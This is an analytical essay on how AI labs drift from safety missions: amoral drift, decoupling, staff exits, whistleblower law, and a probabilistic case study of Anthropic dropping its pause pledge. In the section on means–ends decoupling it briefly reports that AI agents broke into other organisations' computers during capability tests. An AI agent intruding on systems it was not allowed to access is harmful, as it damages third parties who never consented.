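### Competition that punishes restraint

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for a process that can occur even if most shareholders want a company to behave well. Suppose a bidder plans to make a company more profitable by polluting, and so offers a high price for its shares. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her shares will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and sells. The directors foresee this and start polluting first, to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Many directors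 also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, which has the same effect even without a bidder.

BP's retreat from renewable energy after the hedge fund Elliott bought a stake resembles this process. Anthropic is less vulnerable to a hostile bidder because its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its directors. But it still competes for customers and researchers, and its managers can reason, much as the small shareholder does, that their restraint makes little difference if a rival will release a dangerous model anyway.

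Anthropic hopes that competition will reward safety. Supporters of commercial microfinance similarly hoped that high profits would attract new lenders and bring interest rates down. Lewis cites a 2006 review by CGAP that found only three countries, Uganda, Bangladesh and Bolivia, with microfinance markets developed enough to examine. Rates had stayed high in some countries with competitive markets. Borrowers could at least compare interest rates, whereas an AI lab's customers have no simple way to compare labs' risk of causing a catastrophe.

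Competition is probably part of the reason when a lab adds conditions about its rivals to a promise that had none, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But a lab that wanted to drop the promise for other reasons could use the same wording, so its conduct when it is clearly ahead is better evidence of its motive.

### Growth and the loss of early staff

Founders can choose their first colleagues for their beliefs, but a company that hires hundreds of people a year also needs salespeople, lawyers and accountants, most of whom will join for ordinary reasons. Grimes and colleagues describe how organisations then become places where groups with different values compete for resources. They cite research on microfinance lenders whose staff could relatively easily switch their priorities between banking and helping the poor. The remedies in Cornforth's *Understanding and combating mission drift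 in social enterprises* (2014) include careful selection of staff and training in the organisation's values.

OpenAI grew from 60 researchers and engineers to a staff more than ten times that size by the time of Altman's dismissal. It also lost people who might have defended its original purpose. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces these losses from the group that founded Anthropic to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Lilian Weng, a vice president for research and safety, who left in late 2024. It concludes that the 2023 crisis scattered OpenAI's safety-minded leaders among new and competing organisations.

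Such departures can affect a company faster than hiring does, because each one leaves the remaining dissenters with fewer allies. But senior people leave for many reasons, including to earn more money or run their own company, so a list of names cannot show that they left over safety. It would be more useful to know whether the lab replaces them with people who hold similar views and gives those people the same authority.

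### Goals that are easy to measure

Compartamos could count its borrowers and profits every month, but finding out whether a loan had made someone less poor would have required following that person for years. Managers under pressure to show results tend to try to improve the numbers they have, so an organisation can meet its targets while making little progress towards its purpose.

Liberal arts colleges in the United States had a similar experience with "enrollment management", a system for planning student recruitment. Grimes and colleagues cite a study that found this apparently mundane innovation brought market values into the colleges, where they clashed with older ideas about teaching.

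*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes two problems for the boards of social enterprises. The boards must account for social as well as financial results, and they must answer to several groups with different interests. Social results often lack the agreed unit and regular audits that financial results have.

Ebrahim and colleagues also distinguish differentiated hybrids, which keep their social and commercial activities apart, from integrated hybrids, in which one activity serves both aims. A charity that runs a shop to pay for a shelter is differentiated, while a microfinance lender is integrated because its loans both serve the poor and earn its income. The lender cannot protect its mission by giving it a separate budget, because every decision about interest rates affects both borrowers and profits.

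AI labs are mostly integrated too, because the model that earns the money is also the one that might do harm. The OpenAI Foundation's charitable grants are a separate activity, so even generous grants are little evidence of whether the company's models are safe.

A lab affected by this mechanism would gradually narrow what it calls safety to whatever its tests can score. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* found a similar change in OpenAI's public language, which absorbed ethics into "safety" and "alignment". Engineers, investors and partners could support the new vocabulary more easily, but it favoured technical and compliance work over questions of social justice.

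### Gaps between policy, practice and purpose

Sociologists use the word *decoupling* for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what happens in reality. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms in their 2012 article *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, it follows the policy but does not achieve the policy's purpose.

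A clothing company might forbid its suppliers to employ children. If it never inspects their factories, its policy and practice are decoupled. If it inspects them every month and the suppliers respond by moving the children to workshops the company does not know about, it is following its policy, but children are still making its clothes.

Neither gap proves that managers intended to deceive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from the centre, some gaps were intentional and others were unplanned.

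Outsiders can find policy–practice decoupling in an AI lab if the lab's promise was specific enough. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its safety tests. Means–ends decoupling is harder to spot. It is most common where observers struggle to see what organisations do, measure the results and connect the two. AI safety is such a field. A lab could run every test in its framework, publish the results, and still release a model with a dangerous ability that the tests did not cover.

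In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' abilities. The companies were doing what safety policies call for, but the tests themselves caused harm. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers should study what companies' responsibility programmes achieve, not only whether companies carry them out. For AI labs, that would mean giving less credit for the number of tests and more for evidence that the tests prevent accidents.

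### Purposes that last

These mechanisms do not make drift inevitable. Ben & Jerry's board defended its standards inside Unilever for about two decades. The Philadelphia Inquirer became a public benefit corporation in 2016 and belongs to a non-profit, the Lenfest Institute. Ebrahim argues that this structure lets the newspaper attract investment without compromising its journalism. He also cites Health Net, a Californian non-profit health insurer. When it became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation.

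Founders' choices can also outlast the circumstances in which they were made, which researchers call *imprinting*. Grimes and colleagues explain that founders' early claims about what an organisation is tend to shape its first policies and routines, which later staff repeat and reinforce. OpenAI's charitable status is one such choice, and it gave the attorneys general their leverage in 2025.

Imprinting can preserve any of the founders' aims, including those that conflict with caution. OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before Google did, and Anthropic's wanted to stay near the frontier. Both companies are still racing, so some conduct that critics call drift may follow the original plan.

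A new strategy can also serve an old purpose. Grimes (2019), writing for investors in Barron's, called it "a lazy and often false assumption" that new directions must damage an organisation. His work with Williams and Zhao gives the example of Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which relied on its shops for too long while Netflix moved online. But Blockbuster's failure shows only that companies must adapt to survive, and a lab could adapt and grow rich while making the world less safe.

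Fried and Reiter argue that people appointed to guard a mission can harm it by defending it too strictly. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to end sales in the occupied West Bank, and Unilever responded by giving the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling there permanently. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, apparently partly over safety, and then lost their seats. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result, since some of its most safety-minded researchers later left. They therefore prefer guardians whom a large majority of investors can remove. But their evidence comes from only two companies, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under the old board.

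### Steps that somebody decided

The strongest objection to the word "drift" is that it suggests nobody chose the change. Compartamos's leaders decided to create a company, apply for a banking licence and sell shares. OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general in 2025, and Anthropic published the policy that no longer contained its pledge to pause. Even small retreats can appear in writing. Stelling and colleagues noticed that OpenAI recorded a move away from safety drills in the change log of its safety framework.

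Such steps still count as drift under Grimes and colleagues' definition, which includes planned changes that outsiders see as departures from the mission. Showing that a lab has drifted in this sense therefore does not show whether anyone chose the result. Critics and defenders may agree that a lab has drifted but disagree about who was responsible.

A better defence of the word "drift" is that people can choose each change without choosing the overall result. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of a church in which small decisions amplified one another until the church had changed radically. A lab's directors could similarly approve each funding round and policy change on its merits without ever voting on the cumulative change.

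Directors who continue after being warned where a change will lead may have good reasons, but they can no longer say that nobody decided to drift from the mission. OpenAI's board received such a warning before the 2025 restructuring, when campaigners and former employees told it what they thought the non-profit would lose.

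## Do safety-minded employees hold a lab to its mission?

In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to join a lawsuit against its restructuring, saying that the company was betraying the mission that had attracted them. A founding mission helps a lab's managers hire people like them, who can then object when managers depart from it. Such objections have seldom changed a lab's course. Employees showed the most power in November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff acted together to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

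### How a mission attracts staff

People will often work for less if they think well of the employer. Burbano (2016) tested this in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* with people looking for short online jobs who did not know they were in an experiment.

The first test took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for tasks that take a few minutes. An invented company asked workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute job interpreting images. Most had just read about the company's gifts to charity, while a control group had not. In the second test, a real start-up advertised data-entry work on Elance, a site for freelancers, and told about half of the applicants that it wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment".

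| | Mechanical Turk | Elance |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 434 | 79 |
| Average payment asked, without the message | 15.8 cents | $130.59 |
| Average payment asked, with the message | 14.0 cents | $73.10 |
| Difference | 11% lower (marginally significant) | 44% lower |

On Mechanical Turk, the charity message had the most effect on the best workers. Those with perfect approval ratings normally wanted about 7 cents more than the rest, and the message reduced that difference by about 6 cents. A similar effect would be valuable to an AI lab, which competes for a small number of very good researchers.

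The 44% figure is probably too high. A few very large bids raised the control group's average. When Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between workers, the gap shrank from $58 to about $30. Jobs lasting minutes or days are also a poor guide to how a researcher chooses between two offers worth millions.

The workers' reasons may matter more for the labs than the size of the discount. The workers who asked for less were those who took the charity programme as a sign that the company would treat them fairly. In a summary from Columbia Business School, Burbano concluded that "even purely self-interested individuals prefer socially responsible employers". A mission can therefore attract people who do not share it. The start-up on Elance had so far only stated its hopes, so a company can also get this benefit before it has kept any promise, whether or not it is sincere.

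OpenAI seems to have benefited in this way. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, some recruits turned down Google and Anthropic because they believed non-profit oversight would keep OpenAI's work ethical. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the mission to benefit humanity had drawn her to the company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

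### Markov's "smoke screen"

Todor Markov, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, thought the recruits had been deceived. He was one of the twelve former employees who asked to be heard in Musk's case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes his sworn declaration, in which he called OpenAI's Charter "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent" and said it had provided no real check on the company's growth.

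Markov's main evidence was his claim that Altman had lied to employees about OpenAI's exit agreements, which restricted what departing staff could say. He inferred that Altman was probably lying about the Charter too. That is a fair reason to distrust Altman, but it reveals little about what OpenAI intended in 2018. Dario Amodei, who wrote most of the Charter, cared enough about safety to leave and found another company. He may have meant the Charter's promises when he wrote them, even if they later served mainly to recruit staff.

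Markov worked for a competitor, which might be a reason to doubt him, but he also told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. No court tested his claim. The judge refused to admit the former employees' brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions she then had to decide. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a jury sided with Altman in May 2026, but the jury was deciding Musk's claims, not whether OpenAI had misled its staff.

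### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. The option to leave can strengthen a complaint, since managers listen more carefully to someone who could easily go. But Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and managers then miss the complaints they most need to hear.

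The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic illustrates both effects. They wanted leaders who took safety more seriously, and they had the skill and reputation to raise money for a rival. Their new company adopted a more detailed safety policy, which OpenAI later imitated. But their exit also added a company to the race that OpenAI's Charter had warned about, and it left OpenAI without several senior people who might have opposed Altman internally three years later.

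### The five days in November 2023

The dismissal of Altman began with complaints from senior staff. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. Helen Toner, another director, said that Sutskever approaching her was a starting point for the decision, but that there was "no one single cause" (Click2Houston, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

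A third director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board's concerns included lies and resistance to oversight. She said the directors doubted they could trust what their chief executive, Altman, told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Their worry was connected to the mission because a board needs reliable information to supervise a dangerous technology, but they were not accusing Altman of releasing a particular unsafe model.

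The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid". McCauley testified, according to the Mendocino Voice, that she then heard Altman and Greg Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". By Monday morning Microsoft had offered both men a new research group.

That day employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever now said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. The employees' threat was credible because other companies wanted to hire them. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, names Satya Nadella of Microsoft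 and Marc Benioff of Salesforce as the keenest recruiters.

The employees also had money at stake. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported that they were about to sell shares to investors at an $86 billion valuation, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. She had also heard that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter.

The 747 employees who signed did not necessarily put their shares before the mission. The directors asked them to accept the loss of a popular leader without showing them Sutskever's evidence, so they did not know why he had been removed. Once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, an employee who cared about safety might reasonably have preferred Altman under a non-profit board to Altman at Microsoft without one. Employees could also distrust Altman and still want him back, as Murati did when she signed.

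Altman returned after five days. McCauley and Toner left the board, and Campbell thought the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. OpenAI's board had that right but could not use it, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they dismissed a leader whom employees trusted.

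### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

To keep shares they had already earned, departing OpenAI employees had to sign confidentiality agreements that banned them from criticising the company for life. Altman at first denied knowing about these terms, but documents with his signature later surfaced, according to The Decoder. The agreements removed most of a resignation's value as a warning to others, because people who had left over safety could not say so without risking a large part of their wealth.

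Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve former employees who later filed a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI, left the company in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement. After the news site Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former staff from the agreement. The employees got what they wanted because the terms were embarrassing and OpenAI could drop them without changing how it built AI.

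In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to report concerns to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. Several signed anonymously, which suggests they feared retaliation. The signatories could only appeal to public opinion, but California later wrote part of their request for anonymous reporting into law.

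Former employees had more success when they took what they knew to officials. In April 2025, a group of them urged the attorneys general to stop OpenAI from removing the non-profit's control. The officials had the power to object, and the non-profit kept its authority over safety. Campaigners and other charities were making the same case, so the former employees' contribution is hard to judge.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that "some of these former employees now work" at Anthropic. Fortune later added that, according to the letter's organisers, none of the signatories from OpenAI worked there. Someone who leaves a lab over safety and wants to keep working on AI will probably join another lab, and the first lab can then dismiss the criticism as a rival's.

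### Three resignations in 2026

Researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in The New York Times that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", including their medical fears and relationship problems. She argued that an advertising business built on this archive would have reasons to influence people in ways that nobody yet understands. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Scripps News.

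The same week, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes his farewell letter, in which he wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said this of himself, the company and society, and the published passages give no example. Readers could take the letter as evidence of drift at Anthropic or as a general reflection on how hard it is to live by one's values. Later that month Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so his departure did not obviously make the company more cautious.

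Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September drew far more attention. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him accusing the labs of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that he also asked other employees to rethink their work. His post had over 150 million views within two days, but Forlini (2026) complained that he did not say what anyone should do about the danger.

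Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. Giving them up suggests that his concerns were sincere, though he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He told a reporter for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it would have to, because people "under pressure to race" end up cutting corners. He objected to the plan itself, so he could have left even if Anthropic had kept every written promise.

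Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. The resignation may have hastened it, but Anthropic had already admitted to serious accidents that summer and had its own reasons to change its tone. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing. He had gained a large audience but no longer had colleagues at Anthropic he could persuade in everyday conversation.

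### A mass letter and political donations

In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Signing in such numbers gave them some protection, because a company can punish one critic more easily than hundreds. By September Amodei had given his essay almost the same title, and OpenAI had paused some of its training, but OpenAI gave other reasons for the pause. At most, the letter made it easier for executives to do what events had already put them under pressure to do.

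Some OpenAI employees tried to influence their company from outside by donating money to help elect politicians who would regulate it. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules. In July, Fearn (2026) reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a fund set up partly to oppose Leading the Future.

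The two funds took opposite sides on Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who defended states' right to regulate AI. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Leading the Future spent $6 million opposing him, while Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000 supporting him. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on OpenAI's technical staff, gave another $200,000 to a separate group, Dream NYC.

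Smaller gifts suggest that the dissent went beyond a few rich individuals. Transformer lists 18 contributions from OpenAI employees to Bores and 19 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $12.5 million of the $12.6 million in Transformer's total, far more than the employees who disagreed with him could give.

OpenAI tried to distance itself from Brockman's giving. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published in June, it said that it had not donated to any such fund and that employees who give money speak only for themselves. The statement came out before the press reported the gifts to Guardrails Alliance, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting* connects it to renewed attention to the Brockmans. But OpenAI was not entirely separate from the fund.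 A spokesperson told Transformer, for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, had been consulted when the fund was starting up.

At Anthropic, employees' donations put no such pressure on their leaders. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that staff there gave to the same side as their chief executive. They may be just as independent as OpenAI's employees, but their donations cannot show it while they and their leaders want the same laws.

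### Why the check is weak

Shares give employees a reason to keep quiet. When Anthropic listed, its employees' stock was worth an average of about $44 million each. Joshua Achiam, who testified for OpenAI in Musk's case, confirmed under questioning that his stake was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar (2026)). Shares also make it harder for the public to believe employees who do speak. If someone with millions in Anthropic stock warns that its models are frighteningly powerful, listeners may suspect that the warning is an advertisement. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

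But an employee who has already sold some shares can afford to resign, hire a lawyer or give $200,000 to a political campaign. Shares probably restrain employees most just before they vest or before a planned sale, as in November 2023, and less afterwards.

A lab can lose its internal critics without firing them. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. It offered the members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. The Mendocino Voice quotes her as saying it would be "difficult to achieve the mission" without such work. Once enough people like Campbell have left, a lab's remaining staff will complain less, and an outsider could easily mistake that for contentment.

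Growth adds to this effect. Losing seven people was a serious blow to OpenAI in 2020, but Anthropic would lose only about one in 750 of its staff if seven people left. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Confidentiality limits even those who are still willing to speak. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism, but employees everywhere must keep trade secrets, and the details that would prove a safety complaint are often secret. Outsiders therefore get warnings like Sharma's, which are too general to check, and they cannot tell whether he was being discreet or had nothing more specific to say.

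The belief that someone worse would take over may be the hardest of these to overcome, because it affects the most conscientious people. A researcher who fears a catastrophe can reason that if she resigns, a less careful person will do her job, just as Anthropic reasons that a less careful company would take its place. Hirschman noticed that people who think this way find it harder to leave as an organisation gets worse, because they believe they are preventing something worse still. Coxon told Axios there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing on.

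The argument for staying can be right, since a safety researcher who stays may catch a fault that her replacement would miss. She could test her reasoning by deciding in advance what would make her leave, and telling a colleague. If nothing would make her leave, her managers can ignore her objections without losing her.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting a concern, or punish them for doing so, if they have good reason to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company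 with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, defining it as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, though the "Right to Warn" letter called for protecting this as a last resort. Its special protection also does not cover an engineer or saleswoman who learns of a danger outside her own job, but an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.

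Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars public companies from retaliating against staff who report fraud against shareholders. An employee could rely on it after reporting that Anthropic had knowingly misled investors about its safeguards, even if the danger fell short of a catastrophe. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act can use the general whistleblower directive.

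These laws cover few of the complaints employees have made. Coxon had seen no compromise on safety to report. Hitzig objected to a lawful business model, Sharma to pressure on his own and his employer's values, and Sutskever to a chief executive he considered dishonest. SB 53 would most help a researcher who knew her lab had hidden a dangerous test result.

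## How can safety-washing be told apart from drift, compromise and honest disagreement?

A lab can break a promise through deceit, inattention, a reluctant trade-off or a change of mind. Employees may know which it was, but outsiders usually have to infer it from what the lab did, when it did it and how it explained itself. This evidence differs somewhat between the four cases, but often not enough to tell them apart.

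### Five explanations for the same gap

Drift, compromise and honest disagreement can all lead to unintended safety-washing. The competing explanation is deliberate safety-washing, in which leaders know that the company is less safe, or less committed to safety, than they say.

Suppose a lab promised outside testers a month with every new model and now gives them a week. If the lab is deliberately safety-washing, its leaders know a week is too short but still advertise the tests as thorough. If the lab has drifted, its leaders still think it is careful. Each launch cut testing by a few days, and nobody added up the cuts. If the leaders have made a strategic compromise, they know a week is worse but believe a later launch would lose customers to a careless rival. If they honestly disagree with critics who want the full month, they think testers never found anything in the last three weeks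 and that the critics are wrong about what safety requires.

The fifth possibility is that the mission was a pretext from the start. The founders promised the month because it would attract researchers and investors, and never cared about the tests.

Each explanation predicts something about the rest of the record:

| Explanation | Timing | Disclosure | Private and public statements | Repeated revisions | Who gains |
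|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate washing | Duties weaken when they start to cost money | Hidden or in small print | Leaders are franker in private | Duties get weaker while claims stay strong | The company |
| Drift | Many small steps with no clear date | Old wording stays because nobody thinks to change it | They match, and both are out of date | Mostly in the direction of outside pressure | Whoever applied the pressure |
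| Strategic compromise | When a promise starts to bind or a rival catches up | Open, and leaders admit the loss | They match | Weaker in one place, stronger in another | The company now, and the mission later if the bet is right |
| Honest disagreement | After new evidence or arguments | Open, but leaders deny any loss | They match, and leaders made the argument before they needed it | In both directions | Nobody consistently |
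| Pretext | Once the mission has brought in staff and money | As little as possible | Early private papers show other aims | Steadily weaker | Founders and investors |

Knowing who gains is the least useful evidence, because a company benefits from dropping a burdensome promise under almost every explanation. Private papers help most. Tobacco companies' files settled questions about their motives that decades of advertisements could not, and Greg Brockman's journal embarrassed OpenAI more than any press release did. But outsiders seldom see such papers while the decisions still matter.

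The direction of repeated revisions is easier to observe. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that AI companies should publish rough safety commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products. He reasoned that the risks are poorly understood and that research thorough enough to justify a polished policy could take decades. He suggested that critics worry less about a policy's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions it has listed.

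A company that is learning should sometimes discover that its rules are too lax. If every revision makes the rules easier to meet, learning is probably not the whole explanation, unless the company started out too worried, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same lab. A lab can make an open compromise one year and deliberately play it down the next, and its chief executive may sincerely believe an argument that its lobbyists use without believing it.

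### When a costly act shows sincerity

A company can answer doubts about its motives by pointing to what it has given up for its principles. A simple model shows when this should persuade anyone. Suppose acting on a principle costs the company *c*, and the company gains *B* if people believe it is sincere, for example through easier hiring or more customers. A sincere company also values the act itself, by an amount *v*.

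An insincere company will act only if *c* is less than *B*. A sincere company will act if *c* is less than *B* + *v*. The act therefore separates the two only if

*B* < *c* < *B* + *v*.

If *B* is 100 and *v* is 60, only a sincere company would find an act that costs 120 worthwhile, so the act distinguishes it from an insincere one. An act that costs 80 doesn't distinguish them, because both would perform it. Neither would perform one that costs 200, so a company can refuse a very large sacrifice and still be sincere.

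Suppose the company grows and its reputation for safety becomes worth 150. An insincere company would then also pay 120 for the act, so observers could no longer tell from it whether the company is sincere, even if neither its sincerity nor the act's cost has changed. Only an act costing between 150 and 210 would separate a sincere company from an insincere one.

Anthropic's reputation for safety has probably become more valuable as its revenue has grown. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, a post on a software developer's blog, puts the company's revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion by April 2026. If the reputation brings in a constant share of revenue, its value more than tripled in about four months. A sacrifice that was convincing evidence of commitment to safety in 2023 might therefore look like ordinary marketing spending by 2026.

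Outsiders do not know *B*, *v* or *c*, and a company has reason to exaggerate what an act cost it. They also need to know what cost the company expected, which can differ from the actual cost. According to the same blog, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Claude became the most popular app in the App Store and the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%. The refusal may have cost less than Anthropic's managers feared, but they could hardly have counted on Claude becoming so popular.

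Good deeds done in secret are the best evidence of sincerity. If a lab expects nobody to find out about an act, *B* is close to zero, so even a small sacrifice suggests the lab is sincere. The public can use this evidence only if the act later becomes known.

Promises that a company can delete are weak signals, because a company that doesn't intend to keep them can easily make them too. A commenter on *When AI Builds Itself* proposed that Anthropic offer anyone who gave it $100 billion within a week the right to sue if it broke or changed its scaling policy within five years. The sum is unrealistic, but the mechanism is sound, because a company that planned to abandon its policy would expect to pay for it and so would be less willing to make the offer than one that planned to keep it.

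### A worked example: Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, it announced the change and gave reasons. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reports that these included an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the argument that pausing alone "could result in a world that is less safe". But Anthropic made the change when its models were powerful enough that the pledge might soon have forced it to pause.

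A small calculation can combine these two facts. It starts by treating deliberate washing, drift, compromise and disagreement as equally likely, then estimates how probable each fact would be under each explanation. All the inputs below are illustrative guesses, and nobody has measured them.

| | Washing | Drift | Compromise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
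| Chance of an open announcement with reasons | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a change just as the pledge might bind | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The two chances multiplied | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Resulting probability | 14% | 18% | 48% | 21% |

The last row divides each product by their sum, 1.17. With these inputs, compromise is the most likely explanation, though its probability is slightly below one half. The open announcement counts against safety-washing and drift, while the timing counts against disagreement.

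A critic could reasonably reject the 0.2 for washing. Safety researchers read the public policy line by line, so even a dishonest company would have known that it could not drop the pledge quietly. A defender could object to the 0.3 for disagreement, because people often examine a promise properly only when they will soon have to keep it.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not fully kept its promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company's list of past versions did not highlight the change, although a linked document marking every edit discussed it. Anthropic replied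 that its policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level, but the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities.

Quiet changes of this kind are more likely under washing or drift than under an open compromise. The table shows the effect of assuming that their probability is 0.6 under washing and under drift, 0.3 under compromise and 0.2 under disagreement. It also shows the effects of the other objections and of a hypothetical private memo that is 25 times as likely under washing as under any other explanation.

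| Change to the inputs | Washing | Drift | Compromise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 18% | 48% | 21% |
| A washing company announces openly with a chance of 0.6 | 32% | 14% | 38% | 16% |
| Disagreement surfaces as the pledge might bind with a chance of 0.7 | 11% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| Washing starts at 54%, the others at about 15% each | 36% | 13% | 36% | 15% |
| Add the quiet earlier change | 22% | 29% | 38% | 11% |
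| Add the imagined memo instead | 80% | 4% | 11% | 5% |

Compromise leads or ties in every row except the last, but its lead over safety-washing shrinks to six points if a dishonest company would also have been open. Someone who at first thought safety-washing was 3.5 times as likely as compromise would end up thinking them equally likely. Two reasonable people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about Anthropic because one trusted it more to begin with.

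The result also depends on which explanations are included. If pretext is added with the same chances as washing, and all five explanations start at 20%, washing and pretext each finish at 12%. The total probability of bad faith then rises from 14% to 24% without any new evidence. The calculation also assumes that disclosure and timing are unrelated under any one explanation, which is doubtful because a company that acts at an awkward moment has more to explain.

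Futurism points out that Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause during a dispute over its $200 million Pentagon contract. But dropping the pledge would not have satisfied Pentagon officials, who objected to Anthropic's limits on military use.

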